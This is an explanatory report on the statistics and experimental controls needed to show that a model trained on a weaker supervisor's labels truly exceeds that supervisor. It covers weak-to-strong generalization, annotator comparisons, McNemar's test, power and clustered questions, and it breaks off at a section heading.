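# How to tell whether a trained model truly exceeds its supervisor

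## What does it mean for a model to exceed its supervisor?

Machine-learning models usually learn a task from labelled examples, such as a film review labelled "positive" or a chess position labelled with the best move. The supervisor that supplies the labels may be a smaller model, a crowd worker or a group of specialists, and it makes mistakes. A model trained on these labels sometimes still scores higher on a test than its supervisor does. When the supervisor is a weaker model and the learner a stronger one, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They study it largely because people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and want to know whether such systems can exceed the limits of human labels.

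Training pushes a model to reproduce its supervisor's labels. A model that did so perfectly would repeat the supervisor's mistakes and get the same score, so any lead has to come from questions on which the two disagree. Suppose the supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly, and the model disagrees with it on 100 of the 1,000. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 100 questions. If the model is right on 70 and the supervisor on 30, the model finishes with 740 correct answers. If each is right on 50, they tie. A model therefore exceeds its supervisor when it is right more often than the supervisor on the questions where they disagree.

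The rest of this report uses a few terms repeatedly. The examples all come from one imaginary case, in which a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and a large model learns from those labels.

- Student: the model that learned from someone else's labels or judgements, and whose superiority is in question. Here, the large model.
- Supervisor: the model, person or group whose labels or judgements trained the student. Here, the small model.
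- Reference answers: the answers against which someone marks a test, which may themselves be wrong. Here, paid annotators' verdicts on 1,000 test reviews, 50 of them mistaken.
- True accuracy: the share of questions that a system answers correctly in fact. The student gets 850 of the 1,000 reviews right, or 85%.
- Measured accuracy: the share of answers that match the reference answers. The student loses 40 marks where it was right and the annotators were wrong, and gains 10 where it made the same mistake as they did, so it measures 82%.
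- Seed: the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Seed 1 gives a student that scores 82%; seed 2, with everything else unchanged, gives one that scores 83%.
- Checkpoint: a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, for instance after 1,000 of 3,000 steps.
- Standard error: roughly, how far a score typically lies from the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For 82% on 1,000 questions it is about 1.2 percentage points.

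The claim that a model exceeds its supervisor is about true accuracy, but researchers observe only the accuracy measured on a finite test, for the runs they happened to do.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI set up the experiment that later work builds on. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned from a large body of text but had no further training for particular tasks. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

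1. They split the training data in half and fine-tuned a small model (trained it further, on this one task) on the correct labels of the first half. This is the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the second half. Its labels were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "positive".
3. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
4. They fine-tuned the same larger pretrained model on correct labels instead. The score of the resulting model is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for what the larger model can do when its labels are good.

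The researchers then gave all three models the same test and scored them against correct labels. They could do this only because the experiment was a simulation, in which they had the correct labels but withheld them from the student's training. For a task beyond human ability, nobody would have those labels.

To express the outcome as one number, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

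PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one of their smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for the student. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model trained without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student scored 60.7%, and the ceiling, with correct labels, was 63.7%. The student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%.

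With a stronger version of DINO, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, a PGR of about 42%. This student beat AlexNet by nearly twice as much as the first did, but its PGR was lower. As long as the ceiling is above the supervisor, a PGR above zero means only that the student outscored its supervisor. The size of the PGR measures how much of the larger model's ability the weak labels brought out.

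The headline results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models are old. On 22 language tasks, including sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Results were worst on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of that gap and almost never more than 20%.

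Burns and colleagues also tried changing the training objective to reinforce the student's own confident answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. They report some higher figures for runs that they stopped when the student scored best against the correct labels, which they call cheating. No method worked in every setting.

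In nearly all combinations, the student outscored its supervisor, though it often recovered only a small part of the available gap. The smallest recovery came on reward modelling, which is a little concerning because it is the only one of the three tasks that companies use to train chatbots on human judgements.

### Why a student can do better than its labels

A student can exceed its supervisor partly because random errors cancel. A student with limited training cannot reproduce every random mistake in its labels. It learns patterns that hold across many similar examples, which works somewhat like taking a majority vote among their labels. If each label is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of five labels is right about 84% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the mistakes are all the same, as when the supervisor mistakes every sarcastic review for praise.

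Psychologists knew of this effect long before anyone trained language models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then checked how well the psychologists' ratings and the equations' predictions each correlated with the diagnoses.

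In 86% of cases the equation did better than the psychologist whose ratings it imitated. The margin was small but consistent, with an average correlation of .31 for the equations and .28 for the psychologists. The advantage also held on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the equations on half of the patients and compared on the other half, the equations again did better 86% of the time. When he used only a tenth of the patients for fitting, they still did better 72% of the time.

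The equation did better than the psychologists it imitated because imitation removed some of their real skill but more of their noise. People get tired or bored and rate the same profile differently on different days, while a fixed equation rates it the same way every time. In Goldberg's averages, the typical psychologist's ratings correlated .77 with the equation's predictions, and this scatter alone would cut the equation's .31 to about .24. The psychologists also had some valid insight that a linear equation cannot express, which added back a bit less than .05 and brought the total to just over .28.

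The student here was a very simple formula, so a student can outperform its supervisor without being more sophisticated. However, the formula's advantage was over individual psychologists. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29, the pooled judgement reached .35, better than the typical equation and slightly better than an equation fitted to the pooled ratings (.33). Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the equation had little left to remove.

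Burns and colleagues tested the role of error structure directly, on a set of science questions. In one version, they randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as a weak supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In another version, equally accurate labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could easily reproduce its mistakes. This time the student improved very little. As an extreme case, they wrote the supervisor's answer into the text of every question across their language tasks. Average PGR dropped to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a student can surpass its labels, and how easily the student can copy the errors seems to matter more.

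Whether a student exceeds its supervisor also depends on the number of labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear-regression student that has the same form as its supervisor and trains by the same rule until it fits the supervisor's labels completely. The paper proves that such a student can still be more accurate than its supervisor, but only if the number of labels falls within a certain range (in some cases, two separate ranges). With too few labels the student gets too little signal, and with too many it can inherit the supervisor's noise. The student's lead therefore depends on copying the supervisor incompletely. The theorem is about linear models, and its exact thresholds probably do not carry over to language models, but the paper cites a large study of language models in which the student's advantage also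 shrank toward zero as the number of labels from the weaker model grew.

Cancelling errors cannot fully explain how a large pretrained student exceeds its supervisor, because a small model's mistakes are mostly systematic. The student also learned a good deal about the task in pretraining. A large model trained on millions of reviews may well represent internally whether a review is favourable, even when the review is sarcastic. The labels then only have to indicate that this is the property the trainer wants, and labels that are 70% correct can do that.

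Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activity. Probes trained with correct labels on the original large model averaged 72% accuracy. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the same kind of probe, again with correct labels, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, which is hard to explain if the student was only learning to imitate its supervisor.

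*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this idea for small two-layer networks. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and the task depends on a single direction in that *d*-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a subspace of *s* dimensions without revealing the direction itself. Training on the weak model's outputs then finds the direction after roughly *s*<sup>3/2</sup> examples, however large *d* is. The proof explains how relatively few weak labels can bring out what a model already knows. However, it does not guarantee an error below the weak model's own, so it leaves open whether the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the task.

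### Three claims that share one sentence

"The student exceeds its supervisor" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Saying that a model exceeds its supervisor can mean that one particular set of saved weights answers a given kind of question correctly more often than the supervisor does. This is all that someone choosing between two finished models needs to know. The model may have come from an unusually lucky training run, as long as the luck made the weights better and did not inflate the test score.

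It can also be a claim that a training method tends to produce students better than their supervisors. Anyone who plans to run the training again, or to use it on another task, needs to know whether this second claim is true. Either claim can be true without the other. If a method's students beat their supervisors by one point on average, but individual runs vary by two or three points, the method works even though many of its students are worse than their supervisors. A method that usually fails can also produce one student that is better than its supervisor.

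A method's PGR can depend heavily on the dataset and models used to test it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on the labels of a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The team then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they applied another leading method to a much larger model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0, on the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect, perhaps rightly, that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly.

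The most ambitious claim is that models in general can exceed some kinds of supervisors, including humans. The 2023 experiments support this only by analogy, and Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the analogy may overstate how well a student would do. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. The pretraining text also contained many examples of people doing the test tasks well, but no such text exists for abilities that people lack. The experiment with DINO partly addresses the second concern because that model had never seen a category label, but it tested photograph classification, which people do easily.

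At any of these levels, a student can score higher than its supervisor without truly exceeding it. The higher score may be due to a test that was too small, variation between training runs, reporting only the best of several scores, or errors in the reference answers.

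## Which supervisor, and which simpler alternatives, must the student beat?

Whether a student exceeds its supervisor depends on what counts as the supervisor. Suppose three people label film reviews and a model learns from their labels. The supervisor could be the labels in the training file, a typical one of the three people, all three voting together, or one of them with an hour per review and a search engine. The model can easily be more accurate than one of these without being more accurate than another.

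### One annotator or a panel

Suppose each of three annotators answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of questions) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%), so it scores 89.6%. A student that scores 85% is five points better than each annotator but 4.6 points worse than their majority vote. With five such annotators, the majority vote would score 94.2%.

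Something similar happened to Goldberg's equations, which did better than individual psychologists but not better than the average of all 29.

Real annotators share some of their mistakes, so a panel is less accurate than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose all three get the same 15% of questions wrong, perhaps the sarcastic reviews, and make independent mistakes on the rest. Each can still be 80% accurate overall, but the majority vote scores only about 84%, and the student at 85% narrowly beats it. Researchers can't calculate a panel's accuracy from its members' accuracy alone, so they have to measure it directly.

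The student must at least beat whatever process produced its training labels. If those labels are majority votes, comparing the student with individual annotators would be misleading, because it could copy the votes perfectly, score 89.6% and beat every annotator by nearly ten points without correcting a single label.

Another problem with comparing a model to the average person is that the model can beat the average but lose to most individuals. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 by ten points, but it beats only one of the three people. Individual scores are worth reporting as well as the average.

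The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone choosing between the student and one more annotator needs to compare the student with a typical annotator, while someone who wants to replace a whole labelling process needs to compare it with the panel. The claim that the student can give correct answers its human supervisors could not have given is much stronger, and I think the fair comparison for it is with a panel that has time and tools.

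### A supervisor's score is only a lower bound

A supervisor's score comes from one way of asking it questions. A better prompt, more time or a calculator might raise the score, and no single measurement can rule this out. Unless luck or leaked answers inflated it, the score is therefore a lower bound on what the supervisor can do. This matters because researchers usually spend far more effort on the student than on the supervisor.

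A student can appear to beat its supervisor only because it learned the expected answer format. Suppose a supervisor model scores 72% on 1,000 questions, but the marking program could not read 100 of its answers and counted them as wrong. If 80 of those were right, the supervisor's accuracy is 80%. A student that learned the format and scores 78% appears to lead by six points but is two points behind.

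In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) found this kind of problem in research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. They compared the starting models' scores in seven popular papers reporting reasoning gains with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers substantially understated the starting scores, and the gains shrank or disappeared once the baselines were corrected. In several cases the trained model was worse than its starting model, properly measured. The causes included poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings and failures to extract the answer from the model's text, all of which can be fixed without training.

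The size of prompting effects is hard to predict. Calderon and colleagues tested language models as annotators with and without four worked examples in the prompt. On a task of rating summaries, the examples raised GPT-4o-mini's winning rate (roughly, the share of human annotators it matched or beat) from 0 to 0.77. On a task of rating emotional support for queer teenagers, the examples cut GPT-4o's winning rate from 0.55 to 0.03. A researcher who tries only one prompt on the supervisor learns rather little about how good it is.

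A human supervisor's score depends on effort and instructions, much as a model's depends on its prompt. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and finds frequent shortcomings in how researchers ran and documented them. It recommends deciding which population the participants should represent, recruiting enough of them, giving them and the models the same questions under comparable conditions, and reporting the uncertainty in both scores.

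Whether a student trained on human labels beats its supervisor can depend on how long the annotator spends on each question. An annotator might be 80% accurate at thirty seconds per question and 88% accurate at five minutes. A student at 85% is then a better labeller than the annotator working at thirty seconds per question, which may be all an employer cares about. But with five minutes per question, the same annotator would beat the student, so the result isn't evidence that the student exceeds human ability on this task.

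### The alternative annotator test

Often there are no correct answers to mark against, only several people's opinions. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators in this situation.

1. At least three people label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. Set one annotator aside. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
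3. Count the items on which the model's agreement is at least as high as the person's, and the items on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. As shares of all items, these are the two "advantage probabilities".
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's advantage probability is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that model labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
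5. Repeat this for every annotator, then correct for having run several tests, since each extra test is another chance of a false win. They use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. With three annotators, all three count as wins if the largest p-value is at most 0.027. Failing that, the two smallest count if the second is at most 0.018, and failing that, the smallest counts if it is at most 0.009.
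6. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the model wins. The model passes if this is at least one half.

The allowance makes a big difference. Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the remaining annotators 8 times, the person agrees better 12 times, and they tie 80 times. The advantage probabilities are 0.88 for the model and 0.92 for the person. With an allowance of ε = 0.2, the t-statistic is about −3.6, so the model clearly wins even though the person did better more often, whereas with ε = 0 the model does not come close to winning.

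Passing therefore means that the model is an acceptable substitute, which statisticians call non-inferiority. In simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed with fewer than 50 items when the allowance, ε, was 0.2. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε on real data, all four models they analyzed failed on nine of the ten datasets once ε was below 0.05. These models are old, but newer models' results would also depend on ε.

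Even with ε = 0, the test measures agreement with other annotators, not accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that on yes/no or multiple-choice items, a model that always predicts the annotators' majority vote gets the best possible result, an advantage probability of 1. If the student correctly recognises a sarcastic review that all three annotators misread, its agreement score falls. The test therefore cannot show that a student is better than the panel. It also seems especially unsuitable for a student trained on the same annotators' labels, because training may have taught it their shared mistakes, which raise its score.

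Comparisons with individuals have two other weaknesses. Weak annotators are easy to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree with one another. Ties are also common when most labels are the same. In the dataset of summaries, 89% of the ratings for factual consistency were 5 out of 5, so a model that answered "5" every time would pass. Mistral-v3, a small model that favoured 5s, got the highest average advantage probability on that dataset, although its ratings correlated only 0.12 with people's. Giving more weight to the rarer ratings reduces this problem.

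In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a newer version that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than a set margin, 10% by default. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. In many of the passes, agreement increased. But this is still a test of non-inferiority, and a model can raise agreement by sharing the group's errors as well as by avoiding them.

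Where correct answers exist, Calderon and colleagues recommend scoring both the model and the people against those answers and setting ε to 0. A win over a person then means that the model is more accurate than that person on such questions. The panel's majority vote can be added as another competitor to test whether the model also beats the panel's combined judgment.

### Did the supervisor's labels make the student better?

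A student can be better than its supervisor without having gained much from the supervisor's labels. This matters a great deal to anyone who claims that weak supervision works, because the large model may have been better all along. A few controls can show how much the labels added. Here are some made-up scores for the film-review case:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor, as it labelled the training data | 70% |
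| Supervisor, corrected for class balance | 73% |
| Copy of the supervisor, retrained on its own labels | 74% |
| Large model with a good prompt and no training | 77% |
| Large model trained on 500 correct labels | 78% |
| Student: large model trained on the supervisor's labels | 80% |
| Strong ceiling: large model trained on correct labels for all the data | 90% |

The student leads its supervisor by ten points, and its PGR is 0.5. But the large model was already seven points ahead of the supervisor before any training, so the supervisor's labels added only three. Someone who already has the 500 correct labels would gain two points by using the supervisor's labels instead.

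I would most want to see the student compared with itself before training, which takes little work. Burns and colleagues made this comparison on chess puzzles. Their models had seen many chess games in pretraining, all between fairly strong players, and could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, some students solved fewer puzzles than they had before. Comparing these students only with their supervisors could easily have hidden the harm done by the weak labels.

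Burns and colleagues also tried prompting on seven of their language tasks. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. When the weak supervisor labelled the five examples instead, the largest students matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning that reinforced the student's own confident answers was generally better than either. On these tasks, five examples were therefore enough to bring out much of the knowledge that fine-tuning drew from the largest models with thousands.

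Wen and colleagues' study of automated research included an untrained student, using a prompt that Anthropic had heavily optimized for its own pretrained models. Most of the study's baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2, so the AI agents' 0.97 on chat preferences is hard to attribute to a poor prompt for the untrained student. However, the method that worked on mathematics but not on coding relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on coding. Its success therefore probably owed a lot to what the student could already do.

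**A student trained on a few correct labels.** In the usual experiment, the supervisor itself learned from correct labels. Researchers could have given those labels directly to the large model and skipped the supervisor. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, define the outperforming ratio to measure this:

outperforming ratio = error of the large model trained on the few correct labels / error of the student

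A ratio above 1 means the student did better than this simpler alternative. If the ratio is below 1, the alternative did better and using the supervisor was wasted effort, even if the student beat the supervisor by a wide margin.

Dong and colleagues derive the errors for linear models that learn from noisy labels. Each model uses a limited number of features, and the student can average away the supervisor's noise only where their features differ. For example, a student might have 100 features and its supervisor 200, with 401 correct but slightly noisy labels and 10,000 supervisor labels available, and both models able to represent the task exactly. If their features overlap by 90 dimensions, the formulas give an error of 1.00 for the supervisor, 0.46 for the student and 0.33 for the large model trained on the 401 labels, in units of the label noise. The PGR of about 0.55 looks respectable,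 but the outperforming ratio is only 0.73 because the student has a larger error than the model trained on the 401 labels. If the overlap is only 10 dimensions, the student's error falls to about 0.06 and the ratio rises above 5.

The simulations showed the same pattern. With high overlap, the student beat its supervisor but not the large model trained on the few correct labels. With low overlap, it could beat both, until there were enough correct labels that direct training did better again. The exact numbers won't carry over to language models, but the need to compare the student with direct training should, since anyone who can collect a thousand trustworthy test answers can probably collect a few hundred more for training.

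**A denoised version of the labels.** If some of the supervisor's mistakes are random, a student may exceed its labels only by removing those random errors. Burns and colleagues created an example by adding random errors to labels from a simple classifier whose answers the student could easily copy. The trained student was much more accurate than the noisy labels, but only about as accurate as the original classifier.

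Researchers can clean the labels with a simple method and compare the student with the result. They can take a majority vote if the supervisors are human, or, if the supervisor is a model, average its answers over several prompts or train a fresh copy of it on its own labels. If the copy improves on the supervisor as much as the student does, the student's greater ability contributed little to the gain.

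**Equal side information.** Sometimes the training method gives the student a fact the supervisor never had. Burns and colleagues balanced their language tasks so that about half of the answers were "yes". Their method for reinforcing the student's confident answers used this balance by setting the cut-off between yes and no so that exactly half of each training batch fell on either side. They report that setting the cut-off this way usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings.

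Knowing how many test reviews are positive can raise a supervisor's accuracy. Suppose 500 of 1,000 reviews are positive, but the supervisor calls 700 positive. It labels 475 of the positive reviews and 275 of the negative ones correctly, for 75% accuracy. If it instead calls only the 500 reviews it scores as most likely to be positive, and 410 of those are, it also labels 410 negative reviews correctly, and its accuracy rises to 82%. A student that benefits from knowing the number of positive reviews should be compared with a supervisor that also uses it.

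Side information can also replace both the supervisor's guidance and the student's own knowledge. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' study noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right, and used this to judge solutions. On the coding task, they wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked. Running tests is a good way to check code, but it would also have helped the supervisor, perhaps enough to erase the student's lead.

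## How many test questions and tasks does the claim need?

Suppose the student from the film-review example scores 73% on a test of 500 reviews and its supervisor scores 70%, a lead of 15 reviews. On another 500 reviews, the student might lead by 30, or the supervisor might come out ahead. How much the lead varies from one set of reviews to the next depends on the size of the test and on how often only one of the two is right.

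### Comparing the two question by question

In this example, student and supervisor are both right on 320 reviews and both wrong on 105. Only the student is right on 45, and only the supervisor on 30. Call these last two numbers b and c, and the total number of questions n. (When a question has more than two possible answers, the two can also give different wrong answers. Such questions favour neither, so they count as ties.)

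The standard error of the lead follows in three steps:

1. Give each question a score of +1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the supervisor is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the student's lead, (b − c)/n. Here it is 15/500, or 3 points.
2. Find the variance of the scores, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every +1 and −1 squares to 1, so the variance is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Here it is 0.1491.
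3. Divide the variance by n and take the square root.

The result simplifies to:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, the standard error is √74.55 / 500, or 1.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed lead, so it runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. The data are compatible with a student that is six points better or one that is slightly worse.

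Without pairing, a researcher would combine the standard errors of the two separate scores, about 2 points each, and get a standard error of 2.9 points for the lead. The interval would then run from about −2.6 to 8.6. Pairing narrows the interval because a review that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra questions. The gain should be especially large for a student that learned from its supervisor's labels and picked up many of the same mistakes.

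The same two scores can therefore be strong evidence or almost none. In each row below, the supervisor scores 70% and the student 73% on 500 questions:

| Only student right (b) | Only supervisor right (c) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.0 points | 0.003 |
| 45 | 30 | 1.7 points | 0.08 |
| 110 | 95 | 2.9 points | 0.29 |

The last row is roughly what would happen if the two made their mistakes independently, in which case pairing doesn't help. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two scores, so a paper should also report b and c.

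### McNemar's test

The p-values in the table come from McNemar's test, the standard test for two classifiers that answered the same questions. If student and supervisor were equally accurate, each question that only one of them gets right would be like a fair coin toss. With 75 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √75, or about 8.7. The test divides the observed difference by this number:

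z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the example, z is 15/8.7 = 1.73 and p is about 0.08. Two equally accurate models would produce a lead at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. This doesn't mean there is an 8% chance that the student is no better. If the student had won one of the questions it lost, making the count 46 wins to 29, p would have been just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence would have been nearly the same, so the interval is more informative than the label "significant" or "not significant".

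Several versions of the test exist, and they can give different results. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The version above, which relies on a normal approximation, sometimes exceeded the intended 5% false-positive rate, but never went above 5.4%. The "exact" version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities directly, was much too conservative. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it missed real differences. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. It stayed within 5% in every scenario and had nearly as much power as the approximate test. For 45 against 30, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.105 and the mid-p test gives 0.085.

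A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the student is better, which is usually what people want to know. Suppose that, before the test, the student's long-run share of these wins was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After 45 wins and 30 losses, the probability that its share is above half is about 96%. Someone who began with good reason to expect no difference would end up less confident.

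### How many questions are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the student is truly 3 points better than its supervisor, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of questions, a 500-question test has only about a 41% chance of detecting the difference.

To choose a test size in advance, a researcher has to guess two things: the true lead, and the share of questions that only one of the two will get right. The number of questions needed for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is then approximately:

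n = 7.85 × (share − lead²) / lead²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80%. For a share of 0.15 and a lead of 0.03, n is about 1,300. Here are some other cases:

| Share that only one gets right | 1-point lead | 2-point lead | 3-point lead | 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 860 | 310 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 1,300 | 460 |
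| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 2,600 | 930 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. A few hundred questions are enough for a large lead, but a one-point lead needs thousands. In a similar case with somewhat different assumptions, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

Benchmarks are often much smaller than that. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test for AI agents that look up facts and calculate with them, compared models on 268 questions. The best model scored 20.1% and the next 18.4%, but 268 questions were too few to show that the best model was really better (McNemar's test, p = 0.243). They were easily enough to distinguish it from a model that scored 10.6%.

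A small test can also mislead when it does find a difference. In the 500-question example, only a lead of about 3.4 points or more is significant. A student that is truly 3 points better reaches that threshold only when chance inflates its measured lead, and its significant leads average about 4.6 points. The exaggeration gets worse as the true lead shrinks. If the student were only half a point better, even its smallest significant lead would be nearly seven times the true one, and about one in five significant results would favour the supervisor.

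*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to this problem in language research. In one example, a new model is 2 points better than an old one, and the two get the same result, right or wrong, on 90% of 500 questions. The power is about 25%, and the average significant result exaggerates the lead by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. The paper also examined GLUE, a collection of language tasks then widely used. Its film-review test had 1,821 items and could reliably detect only improvements of about 1 point or more over the best model, but the papers claiming a record on it reported an average improvement of 0.57 points. The same calculations apply to newer models.

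Researchers can also gain precision by averaging several attempts at each question, since a language model that writes out its reasoning may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, and going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further attempts would help little, because they don't reduce the error from chance differences in which questions were chosen for the test. Extra attempts also don't capture the variation between training runs, which a researcher can measure only by training the model again.

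### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas assume the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, one problem translated into several languages, or many programming tasks from one project. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten such questions can provide little more information than one.

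Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if questions in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m questions per group, grouping multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For a comparison, the design effect depends on how much the student's lead varies from group to group. Suppose the 500 reviews cover 50 films with ten reviews each, and ρ for the lead is 0.1. This could happen if the student's lead came mainly from a few films with sarcastic reviewers. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 500 reviews give about as much information as 263 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points, and the 95% interval widens to about −1.7 to 7.7. The required size rises from 1,300 reviews to about 2,500, still with ten per film.

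Researchers don't need to know ρ if the test has many groups. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated directly from the results. Researchers subtract the average lead from each question's score of +1, 0 or −1 and add up the differences within each group. They then square the group totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. If the questions in a group tend to go the same way, the group totals are large and so is the standard error. Researchers can't tell from a test's format alone how much grouping matters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a single model's score was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

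*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how drawing questions from too few sources affects a model's measured score. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics templates that each yield many versions with different names and numbers. Across repeated tests of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were just as narrow for the ten-template tests, and only 51% of them contained the model's true score.

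Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where the typical ρ was about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu also built intervals by resampling whole groups from the test. These contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because variation between repositories can't be estimated from just one. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the accuracy of single answers. Drawing questions from more sources is better, since it makes the comparison itself more precise.

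### When the usual formulas fail

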